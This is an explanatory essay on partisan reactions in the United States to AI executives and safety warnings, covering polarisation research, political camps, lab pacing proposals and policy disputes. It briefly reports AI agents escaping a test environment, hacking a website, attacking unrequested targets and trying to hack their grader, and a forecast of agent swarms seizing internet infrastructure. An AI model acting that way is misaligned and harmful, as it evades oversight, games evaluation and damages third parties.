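# How the American left and right respond to AI executives and to AI safety warnings on social media

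## Who is arguing about AI in American politics, and what they are arguing over

Since 2023, the heads of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies have warned the American public that the technology they build could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, while continuing to build it. Politicians, commentators and voters disagree about how to respond, even within the same party. Some conservatives see the warnings as a pretext for regulation, while others want the companies restrained. On the left, some people consider the talk of extinction a sales pitch, and others want to pass laws in response to it.

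Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models. The main ones, with their chief executives, are OpenAI (Sam Altman), which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic (Dario Amodei), and Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis). A safety warning is a public claim that advanced AI could cause severe harm, up to human extinction, made to change what people or governments do. The gravest warnings concern existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. They are usually about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Opponents often call people who expect the worst "doomers", a mostly hostile label.

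Two politicians can both promise "AI safety" and have almost nothing in common, because the term means different things to different people. Kate Gage lists several of these meanings in *The AI Factions* (2026), a guide to the groups that shape AI politics. People who fear a catastrophe use it to mean preventing extinction, scholars of AI ethics use it for bias and discrimination, and Trump's populist supporters use it for the protection of children. Investors in the industry tend to take it to mean regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to protect itself from competitors.

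### The warnings so far

- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It drew 31,810 signatures, and the labs did not pause.
- May 2023: Altman, Amodei and Hassabis joined hundreds of scientists in signing a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as "a global priority". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.
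- October 2025: the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names among the first signatories Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck from the right and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, from the Democratic side.
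- 2026: alarm spread well beyond specialists, helped along by OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment and hacked the website Hugging Face, and by the resignation thread of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon in September. Within days, as Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, reported, Altman ruled out a stock-market listing for OpenAI that year over safety concerns and Amodei called publicly for "pacing at the frontier".

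In May 2023, the three lab heads endorsed a priority without giving anything up. The 2025 statement targeted what several of their companies say they are trying to build, and none of the three signed it at launch. Its supporters disagreed about how much it demanded. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

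### A gap, a split and a dislike

People now often say that AI is "polarising" Americans. This can mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence.

Issue polarisation is a growing gap between the policy opinions of two parties' supporters. It would occur, for example, if Democratic voters increasingly supported mandatory testing of AI models while Republican voters increasingly opposed it. Supporters of the two parties can grow apart on remedies even if they remain equally worried about AI. Pew Research Center (2025) found about the same level of concern in both parties, but more trust among Republicans in the country's ability to regulate AI.

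AI has produced several splits within parties, which can be wide even when the average distance between the parties is small. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium was a form of preemption, a federal law or order that overrides state laws. Gage describes the coalition against the moratorium as a horseshoe, with Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders at one end and Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley at the other. Five months later President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, which put him at odds with nearly every Republican senator who had voted in July.

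Democrats are also divided. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reported that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had ordered a one-year pause on new data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Kristen Gonzalez, a progressive state senator who had earlier sought a three-year pause, was touring the state to press her for more. On the Republican side, activists with Tea Party roots were protesting against data centres under the name Humans First, but sources familiar with the administration told Axios that the group had no influence in the White House.

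Affective polarisation is growing dislike of the other party's supporters, regardless of how much the two sides disagree on policy. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), then subtracting the score for the opposing party from the score for the respondent's own. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) reports that the average difference rose from about 23 degrees in 1978 to about 41 in 2016, because people felt colder towards the opposing party, not warmer towards their own.

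Partisan dislike also affects decisions unrelated to policy. Iyengar and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants chose which of two high-school students should get a scholarship. Around 80% of Democrats and of Republicans picked the student from their own party. Even when the other party's student had clearly better grades, the chance that a partisan would choose that student never rose above 30%. Iyengar and colleagues also stress that dislike can grow while policy differences shrink. So a Republican and a Democrat who both want superintelligence banned may still refuse to appear on stage together.

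Hostility toward AI executives differs from partisan hostility because it is directed at an industry and the people who run it. It turned violent in April 2026 with the attack on Altman's home. People in both parties can share this hostility, so a feeling thermometer about Democrats and Republicans will not measure it.

### How an issue acquires party positions

Most voters have no worked-out view on how to test an AI model. Political scientists have long argued that on such questions people adopt the views of politicians and commentators they trust. A signal from one of these figures that tells supporters which side to take is called an elite cue. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a study of opinion on immigration, traces the idea to the political scientist John Zaller's 1992 work. It also summarises later research finding that cues work best when the issue is complex, when people know little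 about it, and when the cue fits something they already believe. AI meets at least the first two conditions.

Climate change is the best-studied example. Republican voters have become much more sceptical of climate science since the 1990s. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2021) combined nearly 200 opinion polls from 1986 to 2014 with measures of news coverage, and found that these voters were reacting to cues from Democratic politicians rather than following Republican leaders. As Democratic politicians spoke up for climate science, Republican voters became more sceptical of it. According to Big Think's account of the study, the cues came before the shifts in opinion, and shifts in opinion did not predict later cues, which supports a causal reading. An experiment with nearly 3,000 adults also supported this finding.

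If AI follows that path, the people most eager to spread a safety warning could undermine it. A Democratic leader who takes up the warning might persuade Democrats while leading Republicans to see it as a Democratic concern.

But not every scientific dispute works like this. In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, Tesler (2017) found that exposure to the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change but had no influence on their doubts about evolution. Doubts about evolution presumably rest on religious commitments that people held before any politician spoke about the subject. It is unclear which of the two AI resembles. Opinions about extinction from AI are new and probably shallow, so they look more like opinions about climate in the 1990s. Politicians may find it harder to change people's opinions about losing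 their jobs or about what chatbots tell their children.

For several years, neither party had a settled position on AI. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), studied state legislatures between 2019 and 2022, when legislators introduced nearly 150 AI bills, some with solid support from both parties. They surveyed 129 state legislators and followed four debates over bills that became law. One debate, in Idaho, concerned software that scores the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Supporters of a transparency rule presented it as a matter of governing a new technology and kept it out of the partisan fight over criminal justice. They also had an unexpected ally in the cash bail industry, whose business the software threatened.

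Jacobson and colleagues identify four possible triggers of a partisan reaction: how people define the problem, what remedy they propose, who speaks for it, and which existing policy fight it gets attached to. The speaker matters a good deal for safety warnings, because legislators of both parties said they would listen to academics about the risks of AI, whereas technology executives can provoke the opposing coalition. The evidence is limited because only about 2% of the legislators who received the survey answered it, and the case studies leave out every bill that failed, which is where partisanship may have done the most damage.

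Both parties have since begun to settle their positions. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance set AI safety aside and said, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity." Democrats took longer. *When AI Turns Politics Upside Down* (AllSides, December 2025), an opinion piece, still described both parties as lost on the subject, with only a few politicians, such as Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut, raising the alarm. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, October 2026) reported that 21 possible Democratic presidential candidates had nearly quadrupled their mentions of technology on X since the start of the year.

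That count comes from research for Reset Tech, a group that campaigns for regulation, and it covers technology in general, not just AI. The candidates' press releases focused most on data centres and phone bans in schools. The count shows Democrats converging on criticism of the industry, which is far from accepting that AI might kill everyone. It is still a sharp turn for the party. Political Wire's *Democrats’ Sudden Revulsion Toward Big Tech* (2026) quotes Michael Scherer of *The Atlantic*, who recalls that Democrats presented themselves for decades as the party of the digital future. He dates the reversal to Trump's second inauguration, when technology billionaires were arranged behind Trump.

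Some political scientists doubt that party leaders control this process. Kyle Saunders argues in *AIPolitics 18* (2026) that voters did much of the sorting themselves in earlier realignments, moving to the party that matched their existing views once the parties had made their positions clear. If Saunders is right, the politics of AI will depend on people's existing commitments about technology, work and regulation rather than on cues from party leaders, and leaders who misjudge those commitments will lose voters. Both processes could be happening at once, and the polling so far cannot separate them.

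It is also unclear how much voters care about AI. Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *What the Democratic 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes a Republican pollster who found that AI ranked last among the reasons people gave for their vote, at 1%. But in an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. The gap is most likely due to the wording of the questions, since few people name AI when they must pick what drove their vote, but many agree that it mattered when a pollster brings it up.

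### Four camps and some people outside them

Saunders sorts the politicians and donors by party and by whether they support or oppose AI. This works for many purposes but less well for safety warnings, because someone can dislike AI companies and also think the talk of extinction is nonsense. Most people in this argument fall into one of four camps based on how they respond to the warnings.

The industry right consists of conservatives and investors who favour fast AI development with light regulation. It includes the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel, as well as Vance and David Sacks, whom Trump made his AI "czar". They expect AI to bring abundance, and they argue that regulation would entrench the biggest firms and help China. To them, a lab that warns about its own product seems to be seeking rules that its competitors cannot afford to follow.

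The populist right consists of conservatives who distrust technology companies and want to restrain AI for the sake of workers, families or faith. Bannon, Hawley and Senator Marsha Blackburn are prominent members. Some take the prospect of superintelligence seriously, as Bannon's signature in 2025 suggests. Others would restrain AI for the sake of children and jobs alone.

Left sceptics think the warnings make the companies that issue them look good and distract from harm AI already does through biased decisions, surveillance, bad working conditions and the concentration of wealth. The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru are well-known examples. They publicly rejected the 2023 pause letter, which cited their work in its first footnote.

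Others on the left act on the warnings. They may distrust the executives just as much, but they believe the warnings enough to legislate on them. Sanders is the most famous. Murphy is another, as is Scott Wiener, the California legislator who wrote the state's frontier-AI safety law and won a seat in Congress in 2026.

Whether someone likes AI in general is a poor guide to whether they support safety rules for it. Saunders places Alex Bores, a New York Democrat, among his party's friends of AI, but Bores also wrote the RAISE Act, his state's safety law for frontier models. He ran for Congress in 2026 and lost the primary. By Gage's count, groups that favour safety rules spent $21.3 million supporting him, and an industry-backed group spent $8.2 million opposing him.

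The boundaries between the camps are also unclear. Gage counts six factions rather than the four used here, and one of them, the "AI Populists", is partly on the left. Its members care mainly about who controls AI, and they can vote for the same restrictions as Sanders without holding any view on extinction. Gage also treats AI safety advocates as a separate faction. This is reasonable because the political network that Anthropic funds, including $40 million for its main non-profit, supported both Democrats and Republicans in 2026.

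Some critics don't fit any of these groups. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that the labs oversell what their language models can do, which makes him sound like a left-wing sceptic, but he also signed the 2023 pause letter and has asked Congress for strict regulation. Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher known for his work on models that anyone can download, has disputed the fastest forecasts of AI improving itself, for technical reasons that are of little use to either party.

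## AI executives who warn about what they build

Everyone in these camps, and outside them, is reacting to a few executives whose position sounds contradictory. They say that AI might cause a catastrophe and that their companies should keep building it. The argument that joins the two claims goes roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and how likely that is depends on how people build it.
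2. If the careful companies stopped, others would build it anyway, just as fast and with less care.
3. A careful company at the front of the field can pull the others towards safer habits.
4. It can also ask for rules that bind everyone, and governments can pass them in time.
5. So careful people should build AI at the frontier, and warn the public while they do it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei recalls that people used to talk about AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds of disaster. He thought the odds depended on the builders' choices, and he co-founded Anthropic in the belief that a careful company could make the total risk from AI lower than it would be without that company. A lab that is more careful than all its rivals can still fail to reduce the total risk if its presence makes everyone move faster.

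### Is the danger real?

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for his growing worry. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. He says this has drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The other is the Hugging Face break-in. In his account, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. He fears that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

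The break-in happened, and Amodei says that milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The forecast is his own judgement, but other insiders share the worry. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on 6 September that labs were not good enough at monitoring AI or at alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer", as The Rundown AI reports. In July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked Washington to help build a plan for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026). These insiders could all be wrong, but a slowdown would presumably cost many of them money, which is some evidence that they are sincere.

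Even if AI executives are right about the danger, it doesn't follow that someone worried about it should build AI. The greater the danger, the stronger their other reasons for building it need to be.

### Would others build it just as fast?

The argument depends mostly on this claim. People usually shorten it to "someone will build it anyway", which is easier to defend but proves much less. Without one of the leading labs, the same dangerous system might arrive two years later. Someone would still build it, but the world would have two more years to prepare. Amodei writes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to advance alignment. By the same reasoning, a lab that brings the date forward by a year does a good deal of harm, which its carefulness has to make up for.

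There is some evidence for the claim. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying that the company paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". A company that pauses loses ground only if its competitors continue.

It is hard to measure how much one lab speeds up the others, since nobody can rerun the last six years without Anthropic. But Amodei conceded in November that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The leading company has the weakest claim that others would have made the same progress just as soon, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. Karpf adds that the company is preparing to list on the stock market while boasting of a potential market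 worth $30 trillion.

Amodei also says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. But Anthropic says in a paper on the United States and China in 2028 that democracies have a substantial lead in compute, the processing power that AI development depends on most, and that they now mainly need to avoid squandering it. If so, China probably could not match the current pace by itself, and how quickly it catches up depends partly on what American companies and officials do.

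AI executives argue that if their own company stopped, the other American labs would carry on. That may well be true if one company quits alone, but it fails if the leading companies act together, and the few chief executives who run them all make the same argument. Amodei's own plan assumes that labs in democratic countries could slow down together without losing the American lead.

*Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways AI developers could pause together. In the loosest, they pause voluntarily under public pressure. They could also agree in advance to pause under certain conditions, or let a single auditor test everyone's models and all pause if any model fails. In the strictest, the law requires both the tests and the pause. The main legal obstacle is antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Amodei also acknowledges this problem and says that some forms of coordination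 will need the government's support.

### Can a careful company improve the others and get rules passed?

Amodei calls his hope for the rest of the industry a "Race to the Top", and his best example is hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. Almost without fail, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. His account is anecdotal, he has a stake in it, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it.

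A clearer case came in November, when Pachocki published years of OpenAI's internal measurements of its models, although he knew competitors would learn more about the company from them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress: "Thank you for sharing this info. More than Anthropic did!" Within two weeks Anthropic had published a comparable record. OpenAI's openness did prompt Anthropic's, but because OpenAI moved first, the episode is poor evidence that the industry needs Anthropic in the lead.

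The companies' record on asking for rules is mixed. In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that almost all uses of AI at about today's level should face minimal additional regulation, and certainly not a "50-state patchwork". Fortune (2026) reported in April that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI called a newer set of OpenAI proposals a real improvement and liked some of the ideas on auditing and incident reporting. He also pointed to Leading the Future, a political action committee that lobbies for industry-friendly policies and whose leading donors include Brockman. Someone can consistently want strict rules for superintelligence and light ones for today's chatbots. But a politician who sees the warnings and the lobbying money come from the same company will wonder which to believe, and many conservatives already suspect regulatory capture.

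Even sincere requests may fail if politics moves too slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. If he is right, a lab cannot count on rules arriving in time, so its voluntary promises matter more.

### What the autumn proposals would bind the companies to do

Amodei's September plan has three steps. First, each frontier lab would give outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, ongoing access like an employee's, so that they could check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

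Of the three steps, only the one involving evaluators binds Anthropic now. The other two depend on rivals and governments. Amodei says the evaluators would verify, report and help assess, which is well short of the power to stop a training run. He also says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

In his November essay, Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with the evaluators and that a White House accord on superintelligence calls for similar steps across the industry. He outlines a law that would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and give embedded evaluators access. The law would also pace the frontier as a whole and set speed limits so that AI development never becomes fully self-improving. Anthropic has voluntarily taken what he calls first steps towards following this framework, and hopes to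 formalise them. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but this would be Anthropic's own judgment. Karpf had objected to this arrangement in September. He agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asked why the industry should get to police itself.

Altman had responded favourably to the September essay, and on 30 November he and Brockman published OpenAI's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared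 Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. In a passage Faisal quotes, the two men go further than Amodei in their reasoning, arguing that even a perfectly aligned AI might escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

In the post *People must remain in control of the future*, they write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. An outsider could not easily check whether OpenAI was keeping that promise, and the Rupture Brief notes that the post names no outside verifier or government overseer. A short commentary by Downes (2026), with the same title as the post, calls it a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". This is a little harsh, given the September pause and OpenAI's offer of a way to measure a limit, but OpenAI has no set limit to exceed until the labs agree on a number. In an earlier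 statement on the governance of superintelligence, OpenAI said that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems, and admitted that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. The new proposal starts instead with agreement among the labs.

Pachocki suggested the measure on 22 November. A language model first learns by predicting the next fragment of text, a stage called pretraining. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. With natural logarithms, perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice between two equally likely options.

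OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, or a perplexity of about 2.7. Models began solving open problems in mathematics when the loss fell to about 0.76, or a perplexity of about 2.1. A lower loss indicates a more capable model, so a cap on capability would be set as a minimum loss. Labs would agree not to go below it until their ability to monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

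Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss curve, but listed three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

- Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but Anthropic's internal index of capability scores them at 127 and 142.5. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), reports another comparison from the post. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would stop the weaker model first.
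- A lab could cheat cheaply, by changing its training in ways that worsen the loss figure without weakening the model.
- A limit on pretraining alone would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

The capability scores are Anthropic's ratings of a competitor's models, though the general point does not depend on the exact figures. Each lab also measures loss on its own private code, so a loss of 0.8 at OpenAI and a loss of 0.8 at Anthropic can't be compared directly. Kaplan would also track what models can do after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. None of these measures obliges Anthropic to slow down at any particular point.

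### Why the message angers both parties

By October the executives had irritated politicians in both parties. Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* (Axios, 24 October) that lawmakers, congressional staff and other insiders wished AI founders would stop talking and build their products safely. Lawmakers complained that the executives alternate between predicting prosperity and predicting doom, sometimes in the same appearance.

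Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, told Curi that the executives were "tripping over their own shoelaces" in trying to sell AI to the public, and that he could hardly imagine a group "more out of touch with everyday Americans". Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, had written to Amodei that month to complain of his "panic-inducing commentary" and accuse him of an instinct to "wreak havoc" on public discussion of superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, said "you cannot trust billionaires to make decisions to keep us safe" and that executives like Altman were asking the world to accept some bad things in exchange for the technology's benefits.

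Moreno objects to the warnings themselves and might be satisfied if Amodei stopped giving them. Silence from the executives would not resolve Khanna's objection, which is about who makes the decisions. Many Democrats also resent how close technology leaders have become to Trump, and Senator Murphy told Curi that his party should make the industry's political money an issue.

The complaints all reflect how hard it is to interpret the executives' message charitably. If the danger is as great as they say, continuing to build looks reckless. If they exaggerate, they are frightening people for no good reason or, as some on the left suspect, advertising. The executives respond that others would build it just as fast, but a listener who doubts that has little reason to excuse their conduct. Curi relies heavily on anonymous sources and wrote less than two weeks before the midterm elections, so the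 report is better evidence about the mood in Washington than about voters.

Officials had a more specific grievance against Anthropic. In late September, Amodei attended a gathering with Trump and did not disclose safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told US officials about the incidents on Thursday 8 October and published a blog post about them the next evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete, and that it was working with the administration's Super Intelligence Force on a process for reporting incidents. AI companies say the administration's existing process is not straightforward.

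Whether the reply is good enough depends on how much Amodei knew when he met Trump. A company may reasonably want to understand an incident before reporting it. But only weeks earlier he had proposed outside evaluators whose duties would include reporting incidents, and the delay made it easier to argue that labs should not decide for themselves when to report them.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Soon after the quarrel over disclosure began, Politico obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack,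 or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The labs could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also preempt some state AI laws.

Critics soon reduced this to a "50-death threshold", which leaves out the injuries and the damage. Kyrylenko (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*, an article for the conservative magazine *The New American*, asked how many people must face death or serious injury before AI counts as a catastrophic threat. This framing makes Anthropic seem to declare 49 deaths acceptable. Its defenders can answer that California's AI laws contain similar language. But in California's frontier-AI law, the figure helps define which risks a developer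 must plan for and report, while in Anthropic's draft it limits when the government may step in.

Safety advocates objected to that limit. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. He also considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, and fears that passing the draft would prevent stronger regulation later. The preemption clause made this worse, because Anthropic had broadly opposed federal preemption and because a weak federal law does more damage if it also overrides state laws.

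Anthropic first defended the bill. A spokesperson said it represented proposals the company had advocated since June and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". The June framework included outside evaluation, and The Decoder describes a proposed system for rating and assigning evaluators so that labs could not choose a lenient one. But *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that some advocates were "viscerally angry", and within days the company said it would revise the draft. According to Curi, the retreat deepened the distrust in Washington because Anthropic had opposed preemption, then proposed it, then walked back parts of its own bill.

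## The right: industry allies and populists

Republicans had been arguing about Anthropic's motives for a year before its draft bill leaked. The dispute became public in October 2025, when Jack Clark, the company's co-founder and head of policy, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). The essay discussed AI systems that show signs of knowing their situation. Clark argued that, whether or not such systems are sentient, the signs are symptoms of something complex that nobody can fully explain or predict, and this frightened him. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", in a passage that the technology site 404 Media quotes. He wanted companies to be open about what they are building and to listen to people's worries about it.

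Industry allies on the right treat this kind of language as a tactic for getting regulation passed, while populists are more inclined to see it as an admission.

### Sacks against Anthropic

David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, replied to Clark on X on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also reports his claim that the company was mostly to blame for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) describes a frustration that had been building for months before the post.

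Sacks's argument has roughly these steps:

1. Fear of AI makes voters and legislators want rules.
2. Obeying the rules takes lawyers, testers and paperwork, which a rich lab can afford and a startup can't.
3. So the rules thin out the competition for the lab that asked for them.
4. So the lab profits from spreading fear, whether or not the danger is real.

The last step supplies a motive for the warnings but does not show that they are false. The economist Bruce Yandle made a similar point about laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported out of conviction and bootleggers supported because they made money from them. An AI lab could both believe its warnings and profit from the rules it wants, so the useful question is who would pay for those rules.

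Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei published his own rebuttal and aligned himself with Vice President Vance, Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. His best point was that California's frontier-AI law, which Anthropic had endorsed, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main duties, so it is hard to see how the law was crushing startups.

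Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and major Democratic donor, also defended Anthropic. This can't have helped Anthropic with Republicans, who were already hearing that the company was close to the Democrats and wanted its competitors regulated.

### The race with China and the charge of ideology

The industry right's other main objection to safety warnings is that they would slow America down while China catches up. *AI becomes a political wedge issue, creating odd bedfellows across parties*, NBC News Clone's reworked copy of an NBC story, quotes Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, who tells voters that anyone nervous about AI should be "exponentially more nervous about communist AI controlled by the Chinese". Trump made the same argument for a single federal standard, writing that China would "easily catch us in the AI race" if there were 50 different state regimes.

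The strength of the argument about China depends on the rule. American labs would lose a good deal of ground if they couldn't train new models for a year, but very little if they had to publish a safety plan. People who raise China often object to the second kind of rule as if it were the first.

Like some of Anthropic's critics, Amodei is hawkish on China. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* notes that Sacks and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, support selling advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, while many China hawks who otherwise like AI oppose it. Amodei opposes it too, and in January 2026 he said the exports were "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", a remark the journalist Derek Thompson brought up in an interview with Clark. Supporters reply that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. They may be right,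 but if the aim is to slow China's progress, Amodei is asking for the tougher policy.

Critics on the industry right also portray the safety movement as an ideological network. They usually mean effective altruism, a movement focused on how to do the most good with money and careers. Many of its members rank extinction from AI among the world's most pressing problems. Two of its best-known donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, were early investors in Anthropic. The company has also hired several officials from the Biden administration.

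The ties are real, and a legislator reading a think tank's report on AI risk has good reason to ask who paid for it. But sharing a funder doesn't make people wrong, and the network doesn't explain everyone's alarm. Steve Bannon, for example, plainly did not get his views from effective altruists. The industry right also has its own network. Sacks went from venture capital to the White House, and Dean Ball, whom *The American Conservative* considers probably the most eloquent spokesman for fast development, went from the Trump administration to OpenAI.

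### The Pentagon dispute

Until early 2026, this quarrel took place mostly in posts and interviews. Then the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, which was already supplying Claude for classified work, refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved.

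Amodei argued that current models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He also said that surveillance law had not kept up, because the government can already buy records of where Americans go and what they read online, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. "Any lawful purpose" would therefore permit more than most people expect.

The Pentagon argued that the elected president and Congress should decide what the armed forces may do, and that a contractor should not add restrictions of its own. Thompson raised a more general version of the problem with Clark, asking why private companies should build AI if it is like a nuclear weapon, which American law does not let them build. Clark answered that AI is like a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons, and that society has to work out how to govern such factories. Clark's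 answer describes the difficulty fairly, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic should have the final say in the meantime.

In late February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and called it a "radical left, woke company". Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, declared it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued, and the early rulings were mixed.

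Neither of the two limits is inherently left-wing. Republicans have complained about domestic surveillance ever since the FBI investigated Trump's 2016 campaign. But Jacobson and colleagues found that a technology issue can turn partisan because of who speaks for it and which existing fight it gets attached to, and here both happened in a single week. Republican voters take cues from Trump more than from any other leader. Once he had placed Anthropic on the left, a Republican who praised its caution was siding with a company that had defied the commander-in-chief, and Democrats had a new reason to like it. Neither limit concerned extinction, but a voter who remembered only that Anthropic was "woke" would probably discount its warnings about superintelligence too. This last point is an inference, since no study has isolated the dispute's effect on how Republicans hear safety warnings.

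The administration then made its position policy. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from eight companies, not including Anthropic, on its classified networks, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents as a historic step. The presidential memorandum that Trump signed in June forbids vendors to disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's prior approval. This ban guards against a company shutting off its AI in the middle of an operation, which is rather different from Anthropic's two limits, which had been terms of use. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI would leave Americans exposed.

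### The populist case against the executives

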